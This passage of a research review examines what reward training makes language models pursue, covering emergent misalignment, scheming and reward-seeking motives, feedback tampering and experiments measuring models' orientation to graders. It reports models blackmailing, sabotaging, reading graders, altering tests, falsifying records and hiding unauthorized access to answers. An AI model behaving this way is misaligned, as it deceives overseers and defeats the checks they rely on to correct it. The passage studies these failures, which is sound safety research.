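The model can't use the concept to fit the training data, so it learns to rely on others. The researchers tried this on *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Their method cut misaligned responses tenfold without making the model worse at the training task. According to their summary, it also reduced reliance on misleading cues that appeared in every training example, which more data of the same kind could never have exposed. An earlier version, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), completely removed a gender-bias cue but succeeded in only 10 of 16 scenarios on a task where the model had to answer one question and ignore another.

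Human ratings would be harder, because developers would have to find a direction for every group whose opinions the model can predict, and training could use any they missed. They could also remove too much, since a model that can't represent what labelers say may have lost part of the concept of informed approval. The method also doesn't correct the labels, so the model can still learn whatever features make a briefing look good to the labeler, as in Yudkowsky's strawberry example.

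Related concepts can sometimes be separated, though. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found that moral value influenced some models' judgments of grammar and economic worth more than it influences people's. They repaired this by removing selected activation directions associated with morality. They could check the repair against human judgments of grammar and price, but a developer trying to separate human values from opinions about them has no equivalent check.

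### Whether models separate truth and value from opinion

Wentworth's argument and the proposed remedy both depend on the model representing truth or value separately from what people say about it. There is some evidence of this for truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) wrote false statements for 15 historical characters. People of the character's time would have believed some of them, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, and rejected others. Using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, they found that the direction separating believed falsehoods from rejected ones was almost perpendicular to the direction separating true statements from false ones (cosine -0.003).

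They also fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as these characters. It identified itself as the character 98% of the time, but its scores for the period's falsehoods moved only 5% of the way from its average for false statements to its average for true ones. When challenged, it stood by just 14% of those falsehoods. So a model can say what Darwin would have said and still keep track of what is true, which it would need to do to pursue informed approval. But fine-tuning can also affect how a model distinguishes true from false. In a version with emergent misalignment, scores for false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities moved 28% of the way, and the model defended 56% of a wider set of false claims.

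It is less clear that a developer could find the model's concept of truth and train toward it. Sturgeon and colleagues note that their probes may partly track plausibility or coherence. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues found that, across 11 models, probes detect common misconceptions far better than measures based on a model's outputs. But a probe trained on one data set did hardly better than chance on others, though training on several together improved this. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that common linear classifiers do not capture reliable directions for truth.

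The evidence can't show whether models represent what is good or only what people call good. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moral concepts form separable directions during pretraining, arranged much as human judgments are. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) drew moral judgments out of pretrained models without human supervision, using an algorithm that looks for a coherent set of labels. Both results use human moral judgments as the standard, so they would look the same if the models represented only what people call good. Physics provides a way to check claims about the aether independently of what Darwin's contemporaries thought, but nobody has a comparable standard for value questions like the one about the aquifer.

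### What the recent defenses would deliver

Defenses from 2025 and 2026 rely less on natural abstraction and more on how language models have turned out, and they differ on what target training gives a model. Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* that models learn what is good and bad in pretraining and that training on values quickly pushes them toward the good. He observes that more reinforcement learning has mostly made them better at following their developers' intent. He cites a test in which a simulated trading agent, under pressure from its managers, makes an illegal trade. The rate was close to 0% when the system prompt strongly discouraged such trades and close to 100% when it strongly encouraged them, so he thinks the agent was just trying to do what it was supposed to do.

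If he is right, training produces a model that pursues something like informed approval, but from the developer rather than the labeler. The model would correct the $30 figure for the wells, but it would keep ranking programs by headcount if the developer wanted that. The trading test does not distinguish this from pursuing ratings, since a model pursuing high ratings would also follow such clear instructions. A reply, *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?*, used self-reports from 22 models to argue that developers have to aim for alignment because models would not reach it by themselves, but self-reports are weak evidence of what a model pursues.

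Harry Law argues in the Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) that a model absorbs human norms because it can't predict language well without them, and that post-training then selects among tendencies already there. A small experiment, *Are base models aligned by default?*, tested this on Qwen3 base models with 28 requests, most of them plainly harmful. After each request, the model continued the words "I would choose to". Of the verbs counted, the share that meant refusing or redirecting rose from 37% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model to 76% in the 14-billion-parameter one. This fits Law's argument, but the models may simply have learned to refuse by reading many refusals by AI assistants.

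On Law's account, models learn human norms as people actually practice them, which does not imply that they will pursue informed approval, reflective approval or human values. Law stresses that models inherit the full range of human moral behavior, good and bad. He discusses reports that Anthropic's Mythos model occasionally got an answer by a forbidden method and then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection. He sees this as ordinary human corner-cutting. He may be right, but students who care only about their grades are ordinary too, and a model that resembled them would pursue the recorded label.

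*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes one way this selection could happen. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, and each later training example makes the assistant more like a character who would give that response. Insecure code suggests a malicious or careless programmer. If the user asks for insecure code, the same code suggests someone following instructions, and training on it no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. This is an alternative to the higher-reward argument because two examples with equal rewards can teach different things. A few wins for briefings with false figures might suggest an honest analyst who made mistakes, but regular wins would more likely suggest someone who tells managers what they want to hear.

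A conscientious analyst would correct the cost of the wells, question the headcount and perhaps mention the aquifer. So on this view a model could learn to pursue human values as a decent person understands them, which is more than the labeler's informed approval. For that to happen, training must select a whole character even though a narrow habit would also fit the data. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* offers some support, since it found that for harmful behavior the general solution was more stable and efficient than the narrow one. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found such effects brittle and sensitive to surface features of the data such as response length, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes their cause as still contested. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how much of an assistant's behavior its character explains.

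The best practical evidence for this view comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of a set of fictional dilemmas involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting the examples with Anthropic's RLHF preference model worked even less well. When the example responses also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users on their own dilemmas matched the best results with a twenty-eighth of the data, and did better on a broader audit.

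A model can evidently learn a broad concept from training examples that look little like the test. But training on reasons for good behavior worked much better than training on good behavior alone, and the signal closest to human ratings worked worst. Pretraining didn't guarantee good behavior either. Kutasov and colleagues think that where there was little safety training, the model relied on what it had learned from stories about AI, many about bad AI. Training on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well cut blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment.

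Of the last three targets, this method comes closest to reflective approval, because the constitution records what its writers endorsed after long thought. The approval is theirs, not the labeler's, and it covers only what they had thought through when they wrote the constitution. If they had never considered people who will need an aquifer in sixty years, the model would have to get that concern from its pretraining.

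## The view that training leaves a mixture of aims

On a third view, training can leave a model with more than one aim, each guiding it in the kinds of situations where that aim used to earn high ratings. Suppose the charity's manager tells an AI system that the wells will cost $30 a person, and it corrects her. She then asks it for a program that calculates the cost per person, and supplies an automatic test that wrongly expects $30. The system writes a program that returns $30 whatever the inputs. Correcting the manager fits the aim of informed approval, while writing that program fits the aim of getting a high recorded label.

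### What reward does to a model

This view starts from a point about how reinforcement learning works. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, and need not become a goal itself. In the simplest version of the algorithms he discusses, the change to the model after one action is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

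Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action the policy took, $R$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient is the direction of parameter change that makes $a$ more likely in $s$. The reward only sets how far the parameters move in that direction, or reverses the move if it is negative. Nothing in the formula requires the policy to represent $R$ or aim at it.

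Turner imagines a robot that puts trash in a can, and a person who presses a button to reward it. Each press strengthens the computations the robot uses to recognize trash and pick it up. The robot may later discover what the button does, but its training has not given it an aim that pressing the button would achieve. It even has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of collecting trash.

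Wentworth's higher-reward argument seems to count against the view that training leaves a mixture of aims, since training selects for models that get more reward. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favors reaching red objects as much as it favors getting reward. This answer works only while reward and what accompanies it always occur together, and they don't when labelers make mistakes.

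Turner's point about exploration weakens Wentworth's argument more. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the behavior with the highest reward, but they assume that it tries every option. A person who learned this way would inevitably end up taking cocaine. Real learners never try most options, and training can't strengthen a strategy that the model never tries.

In 2022 Turner was considering systems that learn about reward late in training, and he noted that he hadn't analyzed pretrained language models. He has since accepted that these models already understand reward when reinforcement learning begins, so they may have thoughts about it that training can strengthen.

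### Different motives with the same score

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, combine Turner's account with the argument from selection. In their model, a motivation gains influence when the actions it produces cause training to strengthen it. They define a motivation as a tendency to choose actions that the AI predicts will lead to some result. The term describes behavior and does not imply that the network contains a separate part for each motivation.

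Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a reward model's score. High reward gives the motives behind the agent's actions more influence over the deployed model, and so over whatever that model brings about. At least three kinds of agent could get the maximum reward:

- **An agent that seeks reward.** It passes the tests and pleases the reward model because both raise its reward.
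- **An agent that seeks something deployment would make possible.** It might want as many paperclips as possible in the long run. It earns high reward in training so that it will later be in a position to make them. This is Carlsmith's schemer.
- **An agent with a well-weighted mixture of motives.** It might have one motive for passing correct tests, another for passing wrong tests and a third for pleasing the reward model.

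These agents could behave identically throughout training and very differently afterwards. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an "honest test" in which developers credibly offer high reward for a harmful action. A reward-seeker accepts, even though this reveals its motive and may lead developers to retrain it, while an agent that cares about being deployed refuses. An agent with a mixture of these motives could do either, depending on which one the offer activates.

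An agent with only the motive the developers wanted scores lower if the reward is flawed. Suppose 20 of 1,000 tests are wrong. An agent that cares only about correct code passes 980, while the three agents above pass all 1,000. But an agent that cares about correct code and also has a habit of satisfying wrong tests passes all 1,000 too. As with the habit of choosing low cost estimates, selection gives no reason to expect a pure reward-seeker rather than this mixed agent.

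Training might also change what the agent believes instead of what it pursues. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest that an agent that loses reward for refusing to hard-code the answer a wrong test expects might learn that its developers want hard-coded answers. It would then be seeking their approval but be mistaken about what they approve of. Unlike a reward-seeker, it should stop hard-coding answers if the developers convince it that they don't want this.

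Developers can try to remove the conflict by correcting the tests. They can also change the instructions during training to match the behavior that is rewarded, a method known as inoculation prompting. If they tell the agent to pass the tests by any means, it can earn full reward while still following instructions.

Developers also test models before releasing them, which adds a second round of selection. A good test can expose a reward-seeker, so seeking reward no longer gives a model the best chance of being deployed. This selection favors models with the motives developers intended, but also models that behave well because they want to be deployed. If developers respond to failures by training on situations close to their tests, a model may learn to behave well mainly in tests. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

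### What the starting point adds

Since many motives can earn the same reward, the result also depends on which motives were likely before reinforcement learning began. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to Bayesian inference, in which evidence changes a prior probability without replacing it. If pretraining makes the intended motive 50 times as likely as reward-seeking, and reinforcement learning then favors reward-seeking by a factor of 10, the intended motive is still five times as likely. Current models probably finish training without ever trying some reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended), so where those hacks are possible, the models still behave much as they did after pretraining. More reinforcement learning would reduce pretraining's influence.

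Other considerations favor different motives. A single general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than a collection of local ones, but a local habit is faster because the model doesn't have to work out how an action serves a distant goal. Far more long-term goals are possible than kinds of reward-seeking, which some people take as a reason to expect schemers. Training may also favor the intended motives because they are prominent in the documents developers write about how a model should behave.

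Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such documents in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Between pretraining and alignment training, they trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed. So models with different starting points can learn different things from the same examples of good behavior, much as the Llama and Gemma reward models did from the same comparisons.

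The effects of a model's starting point can also wear off. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reinforcement learning taught the model to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AI. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning, but they used training environments aimed at harmlessness, which pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Neither result shows what happens when later training rewards the opposite of what the documents taught.

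### Different targets in different situations

If the mixture view is right, which of the five candidate targets a model pursues will vary with the kind of work. In chat, where ratings depend on how satisfied people are, a model might pursue the labeler's actual output. In coding, where a program grades the work, it might pursue the recorded label. In an ethical dilemma of the kind its developers wrote about at length, it might follow their considered judgment, which is a form of reflective approval. Mallen and Shlegeris mention an experimental model at Anthropic that pursued reward hacking in coding but behaved well in chat.

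A simpler experiment shows how such a condition can become part of an aim. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes a tiny neural network trained to find cheese in virtual mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it toward the corner. It had apparently learned to go to the top right first and look for cheese only once it was there, a rule that had earned the same reward in training as "get the cheese."

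Kokotajlo distinguishes two ways of combining aims. In a weighted compromise, a system weighs all its aims in every decision. In an if-else compromise, it follows one aim in some circumstances and another in the rest. He compares the if-else compromise to a company that maximizes profit but would switch to disaster relief if people nearby were begging for help. A company that weighed profit against relief would already be giving some of its profits to relief elsewhere or preparing for a disaster at home.

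An AI system could similarly follow its written specification only where the specification is explicit. Elsewhere, it could convince itself that the best way to follow the specification is to do whatever gets rewarded. It would refuse to invent a cost for the wells if the specification plainly prohibited invented figures, but it might still choose the most flattering of several defensible estimates.

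The forecast is about Agent-3, an imagined system in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario that can do all the work of a research engineer. Kokotajlo and his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated how likely various aims were to feature prominently in its behavior. The columns add up to more than 100% because more than one aim can feature prominently.

| Aim or combination | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
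|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What the developers intended | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| An unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Things that accompany reward, or help to get it | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Other aims | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| If-else compromise | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Weighted compromise | 40% | 90% | 80% |

Reward corresponds roughly to the recorded label. The developers' intentions come closest to informed approval, though the approval is the developers' rather than the labeler's. Human values have no separate row but could fall under "other aims", which includes the possibility that capable systems converge on an objective morality.

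Among the six single aims, the three forecasters disagree most about reward, with estimates from 5% to 50%. But adding up each forecaster's estimates for the six gives the number of aims he expects to be prominent, which is 2.6 for Kokotajlo and 2.5 for each of the others. They agree much more closely on how many aims to expect than on which ones. These are guesses from April 2025 about an imagined system, so they are more useful as a list of possibilities than as evidence for any of them.

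### How far alignment training reaches

Research from 2026 gives more direct evidence that training can change behavior in some situations but not in others. Most of the alignment data Anthropic used to train Claude 4 consisted of ordinary chats without tool use. According to Kutasov and colleagues, such data had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it left gaps when a model worked as an agent. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The good behavior seems to have been partly tied to the character described in the alignment training.

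Training on situations that closely resembled the tests reduced misbehavior on those tests but not on separate automated audits. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people in the test scenarios, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. Even superficial variety in the training data helped. The model improved faster on the agent tests when the researchers added tool descriptions to harmful chat requests, even though the tools were not useful.

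Similarly, Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Other results show that training can have broad effects. Kutasov and colleagues found that training Claude to advise users on their dilemmas improved its own conduct as an agent. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy, one at a time. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimized for, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is evidence that training can reduce one kind of failure across many situations, but it doesn't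 show whether a model that has become less deceptive now has an aim that would also prevent other kinds of failure.

A model with a single aim can also behave unevenly. If it only wanted to please its grader, it would satisfy people in chat and pass tests in coding even when the tests are wrong. Researchers can check for this by keeping the task fixed and changing what the model believes about its grader. If pleasing the grader is its only aim, its behavior should follow the new belief, as o3's did in the promise-keeping experiment. Its behavior should change much less if it has learned a collection of local habits.

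### Whether broad training favors one aim

Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to doubt that a very fragmented mixture would last. Suppose a model trains in 50 equally common kinds of environment. A motive that helps in only one gets strengthened in 2% of episodes, while a motive that helps in all 50 can get strengthened in every episode. When the developers add a fifty-first, the model has no habit suited to it, but it may know what would earn reward there. Training then strengthens the general motive again. They compare this to how language models learn general patterns of text instead of memorizing each passage. Turner conceded part of this in 2022, when he wrote that training on tasks as different as solving mazes and writing sonnets might strengthen thoughts about reward, which the tasks have in common.

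The argument is weaker if there are many environments but only a few ways of grading them. As Mallen and Shlegeris point out, one motive for each kind of grader could then be enough. Rubrics written for individual requests make this less likely, because they give the model thousands of slightly different standards to meet.

Even then, the general aim could be to do what the person who set the task wants, rather than to get reward. That aim applies just as widely and loses reward only where the grader is wrong. As with Wentworth's argument, satisfying the grader becomes the simpler aim only if the grader's mistakes are too varied for a few bad habits to cover.

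To test what happens when the mistakes are varied, Anthropic researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a large and diverse set of real reward hacks. The model seemed to do whatever it believed would earn high reward in the current episode, even when that was harmful or deceptive. It behaved well when nothing in the situation suggested reward or grading. It may have kept a second, better aim for those situations, or it may just have seen no reward to pursue.

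## When the grading process and the people behind it disagree

A model that pursues high reward could be aiming for the labeler's verdict or for the number that reaches the training run. The two match on an ordinary charity briefing. They differ when there is an error in the process that turns the verdict into that number, or when a model can interfere with that process.

### From the labeler's verdict to the stored rating

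*REALab* (2020) describes a simulated world for studying this kind of interference. It distinguishes *true feedback*, which the feedback provider gives, from *observed feedback*, which the learning algorithm receives and which may have been corrupted on the way. A *register* is an object in the simulated world that stores information, so an agent there may be able to disturb it.

Some corruption of the labels is accidental. Suppose the labeling software ends each session after ten minutes and records a win for whichever briefing is on the screen. Long briefings stay on the screen longer, so they win more often than labelers choose them. Training would favor length, and no one could tell from the ratings alone whether the labelers' preferences or the timer was responsible. The model could learn to write long briefings without having any concept of a timer.

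An agent can also cause the corruption itself. A coding agent may work on the same computer as the program that grades it, where it might read the scoring code, find the expected answers or change a stored result. Højmark and colleagues review several recent cases. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 looked for the grader or read it in up to a third of samples. METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. A Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model pursuing only the highest score would have kept the perfect one, so this model was also taking into account how a person would react.

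In these cases the agents tried to get a better verdict from the grader and did not alter the stored ratings. *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* argues that this is typical. What people call reward hacking is almost always finding an unintended solution, such as writing the expected answers into a program, and hardly ever taking control of the reward number itself. Such solutions are weak evidence that a model pursues the number, because a habit of taking shortcuts would also produce them.

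In a single case, it can be hard to tell interference from accident. *REALab* instead defines agents as tampering if, over many cases, they produce more corruption than baseline agents do.

### Which number is the reward

Even inside the label channel, "the reward" can mean more than one number. A training program computes a score, uses it to update the model and writes a copy to a log file. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers an agent that wants the number in the log to be high. If the agent edits the log, the copy changes but the update doesn't, so training doesn't strengthen its motive. If it can't edit the log, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both numbers. Training then strengthens the motive, even though the logged number has no effect on training. Whether training favors this motive therefore depends on the agent's ability to edit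 the log.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the opposite case. An agent that wants a high number in the training update would overwrite that number if a bug let it, even if the tests failed and the log showed a low score. Developers who looked only at the log would see an agent doing badly, while training made its behavior more likely.

The number used in the update has several versions as well. In basic policy-gradient training, the algorithm strengthens an action at time $t$ in proportion to its return:

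$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at time $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode. Redwood Research points out that with a single reward, an agent that cares about the return on its current action behaves just like one that cares about the reward for the whole episode. The two could act differently in an episode with several rewards. Many training methods limit how far one update can change an action's probability, so above some point a higher score has no further effect. Others score each answer relative to other answers to the same request, which would favor a model that found a way to lower the other answers' scores.

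The recorded label therefore covers several closely related targets. They agree as long as a model can raise one number only by raising the others, which is usually the case in training. A developer could be right that a model pursues reward without knowing which number it would try to change if it could.

### Removing the gain from tampering

Developers can try to secure the feedback channel, but they can also arrange training so that the agent has no incentive to corrupt it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), from DeepMind, describes a way to do this in which the agent takes one action but gets feedback on another.

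Suppose an agent can either do its work or tamper with its feedback. The supervisor gives 1 point to working and 0 to tampering, but tampering adds 10 points to the next rating. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the next rating is for the action the agent has just taken, so working earns 1 point and tampering earns 10. Training therefore strengthens tampering.

In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out the first, $a$, and asks the supervisor to rate the second, $k$, which the paper calls the query. Training makes $k$ more or less likely according to the rating. Suppose the policy tampers 10% of the time. Whatever the query was, the 10-point bonus adds an average of 1 point to its rating, so queries about working average 2 points and queries about tampering average 1. If the policy tampered half the time, the averages would be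 6 and 5. The difference is always 1 point in favor of working, as the supervisor intended.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's true approval of query $k$ in situation $s$, and let $c$ be the amount that the agent's action adds to the rating. The expected update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

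The last term splits into two factors because $c$ depends on $a$, and the agent drew $a$ and $k$ independently. The second factor is zero because probabilities must add up to 1, so a policy cannot make every action more likely at once. The corruption therefore drops out on average, even if the supervisor doesn't recognize the tampering.

Uesato and colleagues compare decoupled approval to having a supervisor read a description of each proposed action and score it before the agent acts, when tampering can't yet affect the score. Decoupled approval gives similar protection without making the agent wait. In their REALab experiments, standard algorithms learned to tamper, while agents trained with decoupled approval avoided it and still did their tasks well. However, a version based on Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action, can end up tampering if it doesn't correct for asking for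 feedback on some actions more often than others.

The proof assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount. Some assumption is necessary, since an agent that replaced all ratings with a constant would leave nothing to learn from, but many realistic kinds of corruption violate this one. If only queries about tampering received the 10-point bonus, their average score would be 1 point when the policy tampered 10% of the time, the same as the score for working. Above that rate, training would make tampering more common. The theory also requires a supervisor who can foresee an action's long-term consequences, because the algorithm considers only her approval of the next step. The method also fits poorly with graders that have to run a program to test it, since the program could interfere while it runs.

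Even if all its assumptions hold, decoupled approval only trains the model toward the ratings the labeler actually gives. A labeler who believes that the wells cost $30 a person will sincerely prefer the false briefing, and decoupling does not correct her mistake. A model can also influence the labeler herself rather than the software that records her ratings. Uesato and colleagues describe a personal assistant that learns to change its user's preferences so that she is easier to satisfy. The database would accurately store her new ratings, but they would no longer reflect the preferences she had when she started using the assistant.

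### Giving a model opposite beliefs about its grader

Decoupled approval concerns what training rewards. To find out what a trained model pursues, researchers need a separating case, in which the grader rewards something other than what the developers want. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, created separating cases by changing what models believe about their graders.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt was unreliable, because models took it for a test. When told that the grader and user disagreed, for example, GPT-5.5 wrote the code the user would prefer. Another model decided to side with users because graders would reward that. So the researchers fine-tuned models on invented news articles, textbooks, company memos and other documents, written as if some claim about a grader were true. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI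 system acting on it, so that models could not imitate the behavior.

The researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in the Python programming language) instead of for-loops. The model concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and wrote comprehensions. In the same way, a model that wants to help users might learn that a grader rewards comprehensions and infer that users like them too. Instilling only one belief left room for this kind of inference, so to rule it out, each set of documents described two authorities that wanted opposite things.

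Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, define the result as a difference between two copies of a model:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here $f$ is a feature of the model's output, such as using list comprehensions, and $\neg f$ is the alternative. The first copy learns that the grader $G$ prefers $f$ and the other authority $D$ prefers $\neg f$. The second copy learns the reverse. If the first copy uses comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 10%, the gap is 80 percentage points in the grader's favor. The gap is negative if the model follows the other authority and zero if it ignores both.

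Percentages can hide an effect when a rate is close to 0 or 100% and has little room to move. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore converted each rate $R$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting.

The main tests used three matters of coding style with no right answer: whether to use comprehensions or loops, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether a program should handle errors or stop at them. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU regulation, which served as a control because it should matter little to a coding model. In each experiment, about 4,600 documents supported each authority's position. The researchers gave the two sides equal amounts of text and a similar tone so that neither would influence the model more just by being more prominent.

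To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the user, the grader or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority for all three. When the grader-pleasing version had to choose between grader and user on comprehensions, the gap was 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, though, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers suspect that this version had learned its role least thoroughly, and the original model already leaned toward the grader. They trained all three on fairly little data, so the check shows that the method can detect a recently trained preference. A preference that developed over a long training run might be harder to detect.

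### What the models did

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning on capabilities. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late checkpoints, whichever authority opposed the grader. The gaps changed comparatively little when users, leadership and EU law opposed one another, so it is unlikely that the later checkpoints had merely become more responsive to documents about any authority. The gap clearly grew on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping a promise, but results were mixed on two of the other evaluations.

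The promise task involves a promise not to use a certain tool, which the job turns out to require. The task also allowed a test of a more serious disagreement than one over quotation marks, with the grader and OpenAI's leadership on opposite sides of the choice between finishing the job and being honest.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
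|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | about 4.2 |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the grader rewards finishing barely changed its behavior, but learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep the promise most of the time. In one transcript the researchers selected, a late copy recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, inferred that the grader only runs tests, and broke the promise. A second task, in which the model can avoid penalties by falsifying records, also showed a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

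Training a model to cheat on tests also widened the gap. Redwood Research had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks where they learned to alter the tests instead of solving the problems. On comprehensions, the average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned altering tests, so a narrow habit of altering them would not explain why gpt-oss-120b now changed its coding style to suit the grader. Kimi's much smaller rise shows that a model can learn to cheat without becoming nearly as sensitive to graders' preferences. Redwood had independently noticed that Kimi was slower to start seeking reward.

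These results are the best evidence so far that training can make a model pursue what its rating process rewards, but they are limited. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so the 87% figure does not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The unmodified gpt-oss-120b was a released model and still had a gap of 33 points, though only on coding style, which developers have little reason to address in safety training. The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run, and most of the tasks were short. A small gap would also be hard to interpret, because models did not always recall the documents while working on a task.

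The automatic grader in the documents both judges the code and produces the score, so there is no separate labeler whose verdict could differ from the recorded score. A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the score recorded in training would therefore make the same choices in all these experiments. The gap measures how far a model follows the whole grading process when users or developers want something else. Distinguishing the labeler's approval from the recorded score would require documents in which human raters prefer one thing and the software records another.

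### What reasoning about graders means

Some models also write about their graders without any prompting. In Højmark and colleagues' tests for reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints did so in 30 to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a checkpoint acted on the grader's presumed wishes without mentioning them. Using a monitor that reads activations, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, its training reward fell and its behavior changed, mostly in style and presentation.

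OpenAI calls reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of a task "metagaming". In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming rose steadily during o3's training while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain it. Incentives also matter. o3's reasoning about being in an evaluation increased over training when it learned that a high score on a quiz would block its deployment, but not when a low score would. Metagaming seems rare in everyday use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of its own staff's coding conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns, though some metagaming may not have appeared in the written reasoning.

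One objection is that most of this is ordinary inference about what the task is. A language model has to work out from a text who wrote it and what would count as a good answer. If the text looks like an exam, reading it properly includes considering how an examiner would mark it. Similarly, a manager who asks for a briefing and says she will score it presumably wants the writer to think about scoring. Whether grading is part of the scenario depends on what the writer intended, which the model can judge only from the text.

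The objection is right about the reasoning alone. OpenAI says that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and that it found no sign of a malicious persona in o3's reasoning even when o3 misbehaved. Højmark and colleagues add that a model could think about what its grader prefers and then ignore it. The important question is whether the model does what the grader rewards or what the people want once it believes the two differ.

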